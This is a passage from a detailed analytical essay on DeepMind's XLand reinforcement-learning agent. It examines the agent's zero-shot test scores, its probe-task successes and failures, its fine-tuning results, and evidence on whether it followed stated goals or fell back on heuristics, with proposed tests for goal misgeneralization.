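This qualifies a popular explanation of the result. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, summed up his view in the Alignment Newsletter as "Diversity is all you need", meaning that a network copes with new values of a feature, such as the target's colour, only if that feature varied in training. He called this a first-order effect rather than a strict law. Shah credited XLand's success on new goals to the variety of its goals and worlds, and contrasted it with an earlier hide-and-seek project, whose agents always had the same objective and did not adapt quickly to new tasks. He expected the XLand agents to fail on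 goals that the predicate language couldn't express and in environments that didn't look very much like XLand.

Shah's account explains why variety was necessary better than it explains why the agent succeeded. The ablations show that training on varied tasks without the filter produced a much weaker agent, and that removing self reward-play as well left an agent with almost no ability. They do not show how much variety the agent needed, because none of them reduced the number of games or worlds while keeping everything else the same.

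A later DeepMind paper, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, describes an experiment closer to that comparison, in which models of the same size were trained on task pools of different sizes. The models trained on the larger pool scored higher on test tasks. The gap was wider for the larger of two model sizes, which suggests that bigger networks are more prone to overfitting a small pool. So training on more tasks does help, at least when an automatic curriculum chooses among them.

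The ablations leave goal-following largely untested. The 10th-percentile score rises if an agent reads its goal better, but also if it climbs ramps better or holds on to objects for longer. A 30% drop without goal attention could reflect any of these. A more direct test would switch the stated goal partway through an episode for an agent with the simpler network, trained on the same tasks. If that agent also pursued the new goal, the variety of tasks would explain most of the goal-following. Stooke and colleagues report this test only for their full agent, whose network already treated the goal as a replaceable query.

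## What did the XLand agent do in games it had never met?

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on two sets of tasks held out of training. A program generated the first set, which is large and produced the best-known scores. The researchers designed the second set by hand, and its 42 probe tasks show much more clearly what the agent did. The agent played both sets zero-shot, with no further training and no earlier attempts at the task.

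### The generated tasks

The first set contains 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. The agent played each pair with seven co-players (the other players in a task), for a total of 11,746 tasks. One co-player stood still and one moved at random. The others were agents from earlier in the project, which had trained on simpler versions of the test tasks or on one part of the range of tasks, such as games with a single predicate. The final agent had never met these older agents.

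The test scores describe an even spread of game types, not a random sample of XLand. The researchers used equal numbers of games at each level of competitiveness and balance, then spread those evenly across different numbers of options and predicates. They also discarded any game in which the agent's goal was always met or never met.

### What a score of 112% means

Stooke and colleagues scored the agent on the test set much as they had compared agents during training, by dividing its reward in each game by a reference score:

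normalised score(g) = perf(π, g) / max_π′ perf(π′, g)

Here perf(π, g) is the total reward that agent π collects when its goal is g, averaged over worlds, with the co-player and co-player's goal that leave it worst off. The denominator is the highest average that a fixed group of reference agents can guarantee under the same worst-case conditions, using either a single agent or a mixture that switches agents between episodes. Game theorists call this the Nash value. If the best mixture averages 300 in its worst pairing, an agent that averages 240 in its own worst pairing has a normalised score of 80%, and one that averages 336 has a score of 112%.

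The researchers compared the agent with other agents because nobody knows the best possible score on most XLand tasks. No score can exceed 900 points, but even a perfect player would usually score less because it needs time to reach the right object. The paper reports no human scores. A score of 100% therefore means that the agent did as well as the best mixture of reference agents, which may not be very well on a difficult game.

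The best agent of the fifth generation had these results:

| Measure | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 95% | The agent earned some reward on 95% of test tasks |
| 10th percentile | 82% | On about nine games in ten, it earned at least 82% of the reference score |
| Median | 112% | On half of the games, it beat the reference score by at least 12% |
| Average on the probe tasks | 585 out of 900 | It earned at least 65% of the best possible total |

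The chart in DeepMind's announcement gives slightly lower figures, 94% for participation and 110% for the median.

The first two rows show that the agent earned nothing on about 5% of tasks and that its score was already 82% by the 10th percentile, so only about another 5% fell between zero and 82%. On nearly every game where it earned anything, it came close to the reference agents or beat them.

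The agent had its highest normalised scores on more competitive games, on goals with more predicates, and on tasks where it had to change several things before earning any reward. Stooke and colleagues conclude that it improved most in the most challenging parts of the game space. This is true relative to the reference agents, but they had trained on simpler tasks and were probably weakest on the difficult games. A weak reference score makes it easier to exceed 100%, so the agent may have been further from perfect play on the games where its normalised score was highest.

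### How little participation requires

An agent participates in a task if it earns reward on at least one of the 900 steps in a two-minute episode. If the goal is to be near the purple sphere, an agent that brushes past it on its way somewhere else participates just as much as one that finds it and stays beside it. If the goal is to keep away from the yellow cube, an agent may participate by standing still. So the second-generation agent could participate in most tasks while its 10th-percentile score was still low.

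Stooke and colleagues looked into the tasks where none of their agents ever scored and found four kinds:

- tasks in which the agent had to put the co-player on a particular floor;
- tasks in which it had to make the co-player hold an object;
- one task that required a co-player to be on a given floor through a combination of two predicates;
- one task in which a rare physics bug put the object outside the reachable area.

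The researchers examined these tasks and judged that even a human could not solve them, but they report no attempts by human players. With these tasks removed, the agent participated in every remaining test task, which is the basis for the paper's claim that it scored reward in every "humanly solvable" evaluation level. Whether a task is solvable also depends on the co-players, which matters for one of the agent's failures on the probe tasks.

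### Well-known games

It can be hard to see what challenge a generated task poses, which makes these tasks less useful for understanding the agent. The probe tasks pose obvious challenges, and the training generator could not have produced some of them. The probe tasks range from one where the agent only has to stay where it starts to a competitive one where two players fight over a sphere, each trying to keep it at the opposite end of the arena from the other's goal.

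The agent earned no reward on six of the 42 probe tasks. If each task counts equally towards the average of 585, it averaged about 680 on the other 36, which means it was rewarded for about three-quarters of the episode. Stooke and colleagues mostly describe how the agent played from what they saw, comparing the best agents of the fourth and fifth generations. They use words like "often" and "usually" and seldom give rates.

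In Capture the Flag, each player has a cube and a base, and a player earns reward while both cubes are on its own base. The fourth-generation agent could reach the opponent's base and pick up the cube, but it often failed to find its way back. The opponent also often tagged it, which returned it to its starting point. The fifth-generation agent usually brought the cube back. It had never played this game, though the XLand generator could have produced the goal, which consists of two "on" predicates joined by "and". The new element was the combination of that goal with a symmetrical arena and an opponent who needed the same two cubes.

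In Hide and Seek, the fourth-generation agent moved erratically when hiding. The fifth-generation agent moved away from the seeker, often up a ramp to the far side of a platform, so that the seeker had to go around. When seeking, the fourth-generation agent stood still once it could see its opponent and did not anticipate the opponent slipping out of view. The fifth-generation agent followed its opponent closely and rarely lost sight of it.

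To see how this developed, the researchers saved 13 copies of the fifth-generation agent at intervals of 10 billion training steps and made every copy play every other at Hide and Seek, in 1,000 worlds per pairing. Later copies were generally better in both roles, although none had trained on the game or against the other copies. They had practised parts of it, since some training games reward a player for seeing its opponent, but in those games the opponent was trying to do something other than hide.

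In the game Stop Rolling, a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward while the sphere is off the bottom floor and the agent isn't holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, earning reward for the brief moments when it was in the air. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down with its own body. It often trapped the sphere against a wall and then collected reward for the rest of the episode without moving.

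Its play was less impressive in a version of rock, paper, scissors with coloured spheres. A player can earn reward by holding any of the three spheres, subject to a condition on what the opponent holds:

| Sphere the agent holds | The agent earns reward if the opponent is not holding |
|---|---|
| Yellow | Yellow or purple |
| Purple | Purple or black |
| Black | Black or yellow |

In one probe task, the opponent only ever tries to hold the yellow sphere. The agent's best response is to pick up the purple one, which earns reward whether or not the opponent succeeds. The fourth-generation agent seemed to pick spheres at random and earned nothing when it chose the black one. The fifth-generation agent stole the yellow sphere and held on to it while the opponent tried to get it back. This earned reward, but the agent could have avoided the continual struggle by picking up the purple sphere.

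The theft fits a wider habit that Stooke and colleagues observed, in which the agent would tag another player holding an object mentioned in the agent's goal, whatever that player intended to do with it. Taking such an object is useful in many XLand games and doesn't depend on the exact rules, whereas choosing purple requires the agent to work out from its goal which sphere yellow cannot spoil.

### A ramp and three cubes

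Two other probe tasks became the best-known evidence that the agent could handle unfamiliar situations. In one, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it, a layout that never appeared in training. The agent first moved around the raised block, apparently looking for a ramp, and then began throwing objects. About five seconds into the episode, a slab landed partly on the upper floor. The agent used its freeze gadget to hold the slab in place, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

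Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations for the throwing. The agent may have been checking whether an object was hiding a ramp, or it may have learned to disturb its surroundings whenever it doesn't know what to do. Neither explanation requires a plan to build a ramp. The freezing is harder to attribute to luck, since the agent had to pick out the slab and act before it slid away. But freezing a moving object was probably useful in many training tasks too. DeepMind's announcement includes several clips of the agent reaching the same pyramid in different ways. DeepMind calls these "glimpses of tool use" and says that the agents' behaviours often appear accidental, yet occur consistently.

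The clips show that the agent sometimes reached the pyramid by moving objects, but the researchers give no success rate for this task, so it is unclear how consistently the agent could do it. A forum post, *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, raised the possibility that the clips were cherry-picked. It pointed out that the agent earned no reward on Tool Use Climb 1, one of the paper's probe tasks, which requires using objects to reach a higher floor. The agent may have failed because the task required more than one ramp, since the paper says that the agent failed tasks of that kind. But the task's description mentions only a single higher floor, and no other probe task clearly matches the clips.

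The other task took place in a large open room with three cubes. The agent had to put the black and yellow cubes near the purple one while keeping them apart from each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. This is the puzzle mentioned earlier, in which the logic is simple but few physical arrangements bring reward.

The agent first brought all three cubes together. After about ten seconds, with the black and yellow cubes too close to each other, it looked over the scene and began to move them around. It repeated this until, after about 50 seconds, it found a working arrangement by chance. It looked again and then left the cubes alone. Since it does not observe its reward, it must have recognised from what it saw that the arrangement was good, or at least good enough to stop.

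Stooke and colleagues suggest that when the agent could not solve a task directly, it fell back on moving things around, looking at the result and repeating. This takes much less understanding of the goal than placing the purple cube in the middle straight away, as a more capable player would. The agent still has to recognise success, because an agent that ignored its goal would have had no reason to stop moving the cubes. This account covers only one episode, so it does not show how often the agent stopped at the right moment.

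In a third example, the agent could earn reward in three ways. It picked up a black pyramid and seemed about to take it to the orange floor, which was one of the three. Then it saw a yellow sphere and put the pyramid beside it, which was another. One would hope for this behavior from a network designed to estimate the value of each option separately.

### Playing against copies of itself

Stooke and colleagues also used the 13 saved copies to test how the agent treated other players. In the first test, one player earned reward for putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on the orange floor, and the other earned reward for putting the yellow sphere on the grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away, so the only apparent reason to choose the purple one was to avoid competing for the yellow one. Later copies avoided this conflict more often than earlier ones, although doing so did not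 raise their average reward.

The researchers ran this test in a single world with the colours fixed, so a copy that had simply come to prefer purple spheres would have looked equally considerate. Swapping the two colours in both players' goals would have distinguished the two explanations, but the paper does not describe such a test.

The second test was based on Chicken, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. A player gains most by dominating while the other gives way, but if both try to dominate, neither gains anything. In the XLand version, each player's goal had one cooperative option and two dominating ones, arranged so that both players could not dominate at once. As training went on, the agent cooperated more with copies equal to itself. It tended to dominate copies taken from very early in training, and the researchers suggest that cooperation may be harder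 with a less capable partner. Unlike in ordinary Chicken, a player that dominates does not earn twice the reward, because XLand gives at most one point per step. It has two ways to earn that point instead.

### What it could not do

The agent never earned any reward on these six probe tasks:

| Task | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|
| Find Cube With Teaser | Get near a cube that it could see but not walk to directly |
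| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to reach a higher floor |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | Reach an object on the other side of a wide gap |
| Make Follow Easy | Lead a player that follows it onto a particular floor |
| Make Follow Hard | Do the same with a higher and smaller floor |
| Sheep Herder | Make another player stand near certain objects |

The first three involve getting to a place with no direct route. The last three involve influencing where somebody else goes.

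In one of the gap tasks, the agent fell into the inescapable chasm instead of building a ramp across it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it assumed it could not get stuck, because it never had in training. According to their list, it earned some reward when the gap was smaller. Falling into the large gap ruined the whole episode, because the trial and error that worked with the cubes depends on being able to recover from a mistake.

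The agent also failed when it had to build several ramps to climb several floors, as we would expect of a player that finds ramps largely by throwing things. If such a player had a one-in-five chance of making a usable ramp in the time available, its chance of making two would be at most one in 25, and probably lower, since it would have less time for the second. A player that understood how the first slab had helped it could place another on purpose, so its chances would fall much more slowly as the number of ramps grew.

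The follower tasks are the most revealing, because they require very little physical skill. The co-player's goal is to be near the agent, and the agent's goal is to have the co-player on a particular floor. The agent only has to walk to that floor and wait. It cannot see the co-player's goal, so it would have to move around and watch to discover that the co-player follows it. The agent did not try this. Stooke and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want or believe.

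The task filter may also have contributed. Most co-players in training had no reason to go where the agent wanted them, so an agent with a goal like this one would seldom have done better than a random player, and the filter would usually have rejected the task. If so, the agent had little practice at influencing other players, even though the game language included goals about the opponent's position.

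The follower tasks also bear on the claim that the agent scored on every humanly solvable level. That claim covers the 11,746 generated tasks, and the six failures are all among the 42 probe tasks, so they do not contradict it directly. But nearly all of the generated tasks that the researchers set aside as impossible required the agent to put a co-player somewhere or make it hold something. Make Follow Easy has the same kind of goal, but its co-player cooperates, which makes the task plainly solvable, and the agent still earned nothing. The perfect participation score therefore depends partly on the test set's lack of co-players cooperative enough to test this skill.

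### Thirty minutes of further training

Stooke and colleagues also fine-tuned the agent by continuing its training on some of the probe tasks individually. Each run lasted 100 million steps, about 0.05% of the 200 billion steps the agent had already taken. A run took about 30 minutes on their hardware and covered roughly 111,000 episodes, or five months of play at normal speed. The researchers used no task filter or population-based training for these runs and did not tune the settings.

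They compared the fine-tuned agent with the original and with a new agent trained from scratch on the same task for the same number of steps. The percentages are shares of 900 points, which is more than any player could collect on most of these tasks.

| Agent | Average share of 900 points |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 9% |
| Original agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| Original agent after fine-tuning | 77% |

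Fine-tuning raised the score on every task the researchers tried, by 340% on average, although the shares in the table only double, from 39% to 77%. The researchers probably calculated the percentage gain for each task and then averaged the gains, which gives great weight to tasks where the agent began with almost nothing. For example, if one task went from 50 points to 500 and another from 600 to 700, the gains would be 900% and 17%, an average of about 460%, but the total would rise by only 85%. The original agent also did worse on these tasks than on the probe set as a whole, where it earned 65% of the maximum, so the researchers had chosen tasks with plenty of room for improvement.

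Make Follow Easy was one of these games. After fine-tuning, the agent consistently led the co-player to the target floor, so neither its network nor its controls had been what stopped it before. However, it had been rewarded over thousands of attempts, and it could have learned to walk to that floor without forming any idea of what the co-player wanted. The experiment did not test whether it could then lead a follower to a different floor or recognise a follower in another game.

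Most of the agents trained from scratch earned no reward, which shows how much the original agent gained from its earlier training. Part of that gain is the ability to see, walk and carry things, which any agent with long experience of XLand would have. The researchers did not fine-tune an agent that had trained for equally long on a narrower range of games, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the variety of games rather than the amount of training.

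## Did the XLand agent pursue the stated goal or apply broad heuristics?

The XLand agent seems to have both pursued the stated goal and applied broad heuristics. The goal influenced which objects the agent went to and when it stopped. When the agent had no direct way to meet its goal, it fell back on habits it would probably have used for almost any goal. The evidence that it followed stated goals is fairly strong for tasks like those in training, and rests mainly on a simple argument about what training rewards.

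### Why ignoring the goal does not pay

A simplified XLand might have the same 12 objects in every task, with the goal always to be near one of them, picked at random with equal chances. An agent that ignores the goal and always walks to the yellow cube earns reward on 1 task in 12. If the walk takes 100 of the episode's 900 steps, it earns 800 points on that task, one for each remaining step, and averages about 67 points across all tasks. An agent that reads its goal and walks to the right object earns about 800 every time.

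A more restless agent that ignores its goal does no better. Let Tᵢ be the number of steps it spends near object i. Its average reward over the 12 possible goals is

(T₁ + T₂ + … + T₁₂) / 12

As long as it is near only one object at a time, the Tᵢ add up to at most 900, so its average cannot exceed 75 whatever route it takes. It could still visit all 12 objects in turn and earn a little reward on every task. Perfect participation is therefore compatible with complete indifference to the goal, while a high total reward is not. (Generated goals in the real XLand never name slabs, which leaves nine possible targets. The corresponding figures are 1 task in 9 and an average of 100.)

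The limit of 75 assumes that the agent can't be near several objects at once. An agent that gathered every object into a heap and stood in the middle would satisfy "be near X" for every X. XLand's other goals make this a poor habit, because it earns no reward when the goal requires two objects to be apart, or one of them to be on a distant floor. That is a good reason to vary the relations in goals as well as the objects. The agent may have been applying a habit that usually earns reward when it began the three-cube puzzle by bringing all the cubes together, although the goal required two of them to be apart.

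The argument works only if the goal is independent of everything else the agent can see. If goals about spheres came mostly with worlds in which the sphere was on high ground, climbing would help whether or not the agent looked for the sphere. Stooke and colleagues generated worlds and games separately, which should prevent such links, but their task filter could have reintroduced some. The earlier example was an agent that climbs whenever its goal names a sphere. Suppose, with invented percentages, that half of the generated worlds have the sphere on high ground, and that the filter accepts 60% of the tasks with high spheres and 10% of those with low ones. The sphere is then on high ground in six out of seven of the sphere tasks that the agent trains on, even though the generator made high and low spheres equally common. The remaining seventh of the tasks might still be enough to correct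 the habit, since roughly 10% was enough in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes.

### The errors that training leaves alone

The same reasoning shows which mistakes training leaves uncorrected. If a statement C is true in every training task, an agent that always follows its stated goal will act the same throughout training as one that follows it only while C is true. Both collect the same reward, so the learning algorithm has no basis for selecting one over the other.

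The chasm that trapped the agent was a case of this kind, with C as "I can always get back out". That belief was about the terrain, but others are more directly about the goal. Since training worlds probably had one object of every type, as the evaluation worlds did, an agent could safely believe that anything its goal names is somewhere in the arena. If its goal is to be near the purple sphere or the yellow cube, and a researcher removes the purple sphere, an agent with this belief might spend the episode searching for the sphere when it could have walked to the cube.

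By contrast, colours, shapes, positions and relations varied from game to game, so we can be fairly confident that the agent learned to tell "near the purple sphere" from "near the black sphere".

### Changing the goal partway through

In one test, Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. They took 500 tasks from the test set whose goal was a single predicate and ran each for 1,350 steps, one and a half times the normal length. After 450 steps they replaced the goal with a different one, and they counted only the reward from the remaining 900 steps. For comparison, they ran the same agent on the same tasks but wiped its memory when the goal changed, as though a new episode with a fixed goal were starting. The two sets of scores were almost exactly the same.

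This rules out one way of misunderstanding the goal, which is to commit to the first goal received. An agent that did this would have stayed by the black pyramid after its goal changed to the yellow cube. It would never have lost any reward in training by doing so.

On its own, the result does not show that the agent was using the goal at all, because an agent that ignored every goal would also score the same with or without a change. But the XLand agent scored well on tasks with many different goals, as in the 12-object example, which suggests that it wasn't ignoring them.

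The network's design also made the result likely. Its memory never receives the goal, so the agent can hardly retain an old goal except through traces its earlier behaviour left in its observations. The test is therefore better evidence about this network than about what an agent learns from a wide variety of games.

The conditions were also easy. Each goal had only one predicate, and Stooke and colleagues kept the setting simple by having the other players stand still. Changing goals is harder when the agent has already rearranged several objects for the old goal, or when an opponent is about to take the object it now needs, so the result may not hold for more complicated games.

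The agent that kept its memory had spent 450 steps in the arena and had a chance to see where things were. If it used that knowledge, it should have reached its new target sooner than the agent whose memory had just been wiped. Saving 50 steps would have raised a score of 800 by about 6%. The scores were nearly equal, which suggests that the agent made little use of what it had seen while pursuing something else, or that the tasks were so easy that the knowledge hardly mattered.

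### What the network represented

Stooke and colleagues also looked for signs of the goal inside the network. They recorded its internal activity over 30,000 episodes and used a Kohonen network to arrange the recordings on a map, with similar patterns of activity close together. Then they checked whether a given fact, such as "the agent is holding something", was true mostly in certain regions of the map, which would let them guess the fact from the region alone.

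The researchers judged these guesses by balanced accuracy, the average of how often the guess is right when the fact is true and how often it is right when the fact is false. Blind guessing gives 50%. If the map correctly identifies 86% of the moments when the agent is holding something and 78% of the moments when it isn't, its balanced accuracy is 82%. They counted a fact as present in part of the network if the balanced accuracy was at least 80%.

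By this standard, the network represents whether the agent is currently in a rewarding state. The agent never receives its reward as an input, so the network has to work this out from the goal and what the agent sees. The researchers also found a clear representation of a stricter condition, that the agent is in a rewarding state and the network's predictions about the relevant predicates are correct. They did not find a representation of the truth of all the predicates in the goal, including those in options the agent wasn't pursuing. They conclude that the agent understands the state of the world well but narrowly, attending to whichever option it is following. DeepMind's announcement goes a little further, stating that the agents "clearly recognise the reward states of their environment".

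The network's representation of whether its goal is met is better evidence of goal pursuit than the scores alone, because a policy made only of goal-blind habits would not need one. But training taught the network much of this directly, through the side task on predicates. Training also included a second estimate of future reward that, unlike the network's own, had access to the last reward, and a penalty pulled the network's estimate towards it. The representation of rewarding states therefore need not have arisen because the agent had to pursue many goals.

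Finding information in a network doesn't show that the agent acts on it. In CoinRun, the critic assigned high value to the spot by the end wall, but the policy ran past it. One can test whether the information affects behavior by changing the network's activity and watching what the agent does, as Mini and colleagues did when they steered their maze agent by changing a single activation. Stooke and colleagues read the XLand agent's activity but did not change it.

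The finding that the network ignores other options is also less certain than it looks, because the map records the broadest differences between patterns of activity and can miss a fact that affects them only slightly. The side task trained the network to predict every predicate relevant to the goal, so if its predictions were at all accurate, it held information about the other options in some form.

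The network's values for a goal and its options were consistent about 90% of the time, but this is even weaker evidence. Training penalized inconsistency, and a network that gave everything the same value would always be consistent without understanding its goal.

The individual episodes are more informative because they connect what the network represented with what the agent did. About 2.5 seconds into one episode, the yellow sphere came into view and the network's value for the option involving it rose sharply. The agent then dropped its plan to take the black pyramid to the orange floor and pursued that option instead. In the task without a ramp, the value estimate jumped when the frozen slab and the pyramid were both in view. The network's activity at that point closely resembled its activity at the end of the pyramid-and-sphere episode, although the two goals were different. Stooke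 and colleagues call this a "content" state.

In the three-cube puzzle, the agent stopped moving the cubes once they were in a rewarding arrangement, but according to Stooke and colleagues its internal state was "still clearly not content". Perhaps a faint signal of success was enough to stop it, or perhaps it stopped for some other reason; we can't tell from a single episode. This is the best-known example of the agent recognising success, yet the network's own estimate did not clearly register that success.

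### Trial and error in the service of a goal

DeepMind wrote that the agent typically showed "general, heuristic behaviours" that apply to many tasks, and that it was "difficult to pinpoint intentionality" in them. Stooke and colleagues similarly explained the three-cube puzzle result as the agent falling back on shuffling objects. So the researchers themselves credit heuristics with some of their most striking results.

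Shuffling objects is a heuristic, but stopping when the goal is met is not, because the right moment to stop depends entirely on the goal. Put together, they make a simple procedure:

1. If the scene satisfies the stated goal, leave it alone.
2. If there is an obvious way to satisfy the goal, take it.
3. Otherwise, move things around and look again.

An agent that runs this procedure pursues its stated goal, and the procedure's third step is a heuristic. So the two accounts conflict only if one of them has to explain everything the agent does. It makes more sense to ask which parts of the agent's behaviour depend on the goal.

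| Behaviour | Does it depend on the stated goal? |
|---|---|
| Choosing which object to go to | Yes, or the agent could not score well across so many goals |
| Deciding when to stop | Probably, though the evidence comes from a few episodes and from reading the network |
| Throwing or shuffling objects when stuck | Apparently not |
| Tagging a player who holds an object | Partly: the object has to be related to the goal, but the other player's intention makes no difference |
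| Seeking out another player to see what it is doing | Little, by Stooke and colleagues' description |

A high score does not show how much the agent relied on heuristics. In the three-cube puzzle, the agent found a working arrangement after about 50 seconds of a two-minute episode. If it then left the cubes alone, it earned reward for about 70 seconds, or roughly 525 points out of 900. An agent that understood the puzzle and finished in 15 seconds would earn about 790, so the agent that succeeded by luck would earn about two-thirds as much. Both would count as participating.

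The gap is even wider on tasks that need several lucky steps or where a mistake is permanent, as the agent's failures with multiple ramps and the chasm showed.

A useful experiment would put the agent in the same room with the same three cubes under two different goals and compare how it moves them before it succeeds. If the goal guides the search, the movements should differ from the start. If the agent shuffles the cubes the same way under both goals and differs only in when it stops, it is using the goal to check the outcome.

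### Does success at many goals require a model of the world?

There is a theoretical argument that a sufficiently capable agent can't rely on shallow habits. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, which is a set of estimates P̂(s′ | s, a) of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The proof recovers these estimates from the agent's choices alone, so the agent need not have a separate component for them.

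The proof works by giving the agent carefully chosen dilemmas. Suppose we want to know how often a thrown slab lands on a ledge. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a left button and then make ten throws of which at most k land on the ledge, or press a right button and then make ten throws of which more than k do. If the true chance is 60%, the right button is better for k = 5, since more than five throws land with probability 0.63. The left button is better for k = 6, since at most six land with probability 0.62. A capable agent therefore switches buttons between k = 5 and k = 6, and from this we can infer that the chance is about 0.6. By repeating this for every state and action, we can reconstruct the environment.

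The precision depends on two numbers. One is the goal's depth n, the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. The other is the failure rate δ. The agent must achieve every goal of depth up to n with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. The theorem then guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.75 for goals of depth 2, which is too large to be useful, but 0.07 for goals of depth 101. So an agent that can handle long sequences of sub-goals must have a fairly accurate model, even if it often fails. The proof uses only a small subset of the goals, so the agent doesn't have to succeed at all of them.

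The XLand agent meets few of the conditions.

| Condition of the theorem | The XLand agent |
|---|---|
| The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions | Roughly true of any computer simulation, though XLand has far too many states to list |
| The agent can get from any state to any other | Mostly true within one world, because the terrain has no traps |
| The chances of each outcome do not change over time | True of the physics, but other players may react to what happened earlier |
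| The agent sees the whole state | False: it has a first-person view |
| The agent always takes the same action in the same situation | False: it samples its actions from a probability distribution |
| Its failure rate is bounded relative to the best possible agent | Unknown, because nobody knows the best possible scores |
| Its goals include sequences of two or more sub-goals | False: XLand goals refer only to the present state |

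Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, later removes two of these obstacles by extending the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose actions at random. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, and the error bound shrinks more slowly as goals get deeper. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to succeed only at goals with two alternatives, though these goals must still be deep.

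The last condition is the most serious problem, because XLand's goals have a depth of one, and at that depth Richens and colleagues' bound is trivial. They also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action without having learned anything about the environment's probabilities. But an XLand goal such as "be near the purple sphere" may take hundreds of steps to achieve despite having a depth of one, so neither result settles whether the agent needs a model. Changing the goal partway through doesn't create a deeper goal, since the agent can't see the second goal while it is working on the first.

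The theorem's conditions may matter less in practice than in theory. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error, as long as the agent did well on average at deep goals. Nobody has tried this on an XLand agent. XLand is vastly larger, and its goal language cannot express the dilemmas that the method uses.

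Even if the XLand agent contained a world model, this would not settle which goal it pursued. Richens and colleagues assume that an agent succeeds at the goals it receives. They also point out that their theorem proves that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it, and that an accurate model can serve any well-defined objective. An agent that expertly pursued a proxy could therefore have just as good a model.

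The theorem's proof depends only on the agent's behavior, so a large enough collection of heuristics that worked on every long sequence of sub-goals would itself contain a world model. The contrast between heuristics and understanding therefore applies only to agents that fall short of this, and the XLand agent fell short on exactly the tasks that needed several steps in order.

Richens and colleagues also combine their theorem with an earlier one about agents that adapt to changed environments, and argue that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. The XLand agent succeeded mostly at new goals under familiar physics. Some new worlds, such as the one without a ramp, changed what the agent had to do, but success with new goals gives little assurance that it could adapt to changes in how the world works.

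### How readers took the result

Readers in 2021 disagreed mostly about how general the agent's skills were. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, called the agent the GPT-1 of goal-directed AI, after OpenAI's first and smallest GPT language model. He saw it as a proof of concept and expected a counterpart to GPT-3 after two more papers and a few more factors of ten in computing power.

*How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* describes the agent as "probably significantly stupider than a mouse" but still among the smartest artificial agents to date, and predicts progress from scaling up. The post suggests that the agent would easily have solved the ramp-building tasks if its training worlds had included places it could reach only by building a ramp. It is plausible that more varied worlds would have helped, but this implies that the agent's abilities depended on what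 the generator contained.

In the same post, the author is more doubtful about the agent's goal-following, objecting that training the network to predict the truth of each predicate "feels like cheating" and would be impossible with a sufficiently expressive goal language. For similar reasons, the author gives the agent little credit for switching between options.

A commenter on the post who had worked on reinforcement learning in smaller randomized environments expected such agents to be very hard to align, because designers would struggle to express human values in a goal language this limited.

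In the Alignment Newsletter's summary of the paper, a contributor named Zach wrote that the agents appeared to use general tactics such as decision-making, tool use and experimentation. Rohin Shah, the newsletter's editor, thought they had learned "general strategies for solving a specific class of games in XLand", not general strategies for problem solving, and worried that his readers would conclude too much from the result.

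Shah's reading fits the evidence best. It allows for real goal-following within XLand and explains why trial and error worked there, but gives no reason to expect either to carry over to environments where the features that stayed constant in XLand are different. Kokotajlo's comparison was about where the method might lead, so the agent's limits in 2021 don't refute it. But it assumes that the agent was goal-directed, which the published tests left largely open.

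### The test that is missing

None of the published XLand tests separates the stated goal from a feature of the world that had always coincided with it during training. Langosco and colleagues did this for the intended goal in CoinRun by moving the coin from where it had always been during training.

The goal change comes closest to separating the stated goal from a proxy, because the first goal the agent received and its current goal had always been the same in training. But the network had almost no way to retain the first goal, so it was unlikely to have learned to pursue that one instead. The chasm broke a regularity in the training terrain, but the agent could reach its target there only by building a ramp, which it could barely do. Its failure therefore doesn't show whether it preferred something else to its stated goal. The thousands of generated test tasks came from the same kind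 of generator as the training tasks, so any proxy that always agreed with the goal in training would usually have agreed with it in those tests too.

A researcher could run such a test in two ways. The first is to look for a proxy that the original agent might already have. The simulator decides whether the agent is near a purple sphere, but the agent has only its camera view, and in training nothing but a purple sphere looked like one. The researcher could paint a purple disc on a wall near the agent and put the real sphere in plain sight farther away. An agent that stopped at the disc would have learned to seek a certain view. Some people would call this a mistake of perception rather than a wrong goal, which would be reasonable if the agent walked round the disc and then went to the sphere.

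The other way is to plant a proxy deliberately. Researchers could train a new agent in a version of XLand where, whenever the goal names a sphere, the sphere is on the highest platform, and everything else varies as before. They could then test the agent with the sphere on the ground. If it climbed to the empty platform, the variety in its other games would not have kept it from learning the shortcut. If it went to the sphere, that would be evidence that training on many goals teaches an agent to pursue its stated goal, even where a shortcut had always worked.

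## What did later agents trained on generated tasks add?

DeepMind ran neither of these experiments on its next agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent). Instead, it changed how objects behave, which had been the same in every earlier XLand task. Each of AdA's tasks had its own rules for turning objects into other objects, and AdA often had to discover those rules by trial and error.

### Rules the player has to discover

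*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes DeepMind's new task space, XLand 2.0. Its main addition is the production rule, which has a condition, such as "the yellow sphere is near the black cube", and a list of new objects, such as a purple cube. As soon as the condition is true, the sphere and the black cube vanish and the purple cube appears. If the list is empty, the two objects vanish and nothing replaces them.

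A game now consists of a goal and production rules, and it can hide those rules to different degrees. It can hide a whole rule, so that the player knows only that a rule exists, or hide one object everywhere it occurs in the rules. It can also hide a relation, so that the player knows a rule involves a sphere and a cube but not whether they have to touch or one has to "see" the other.

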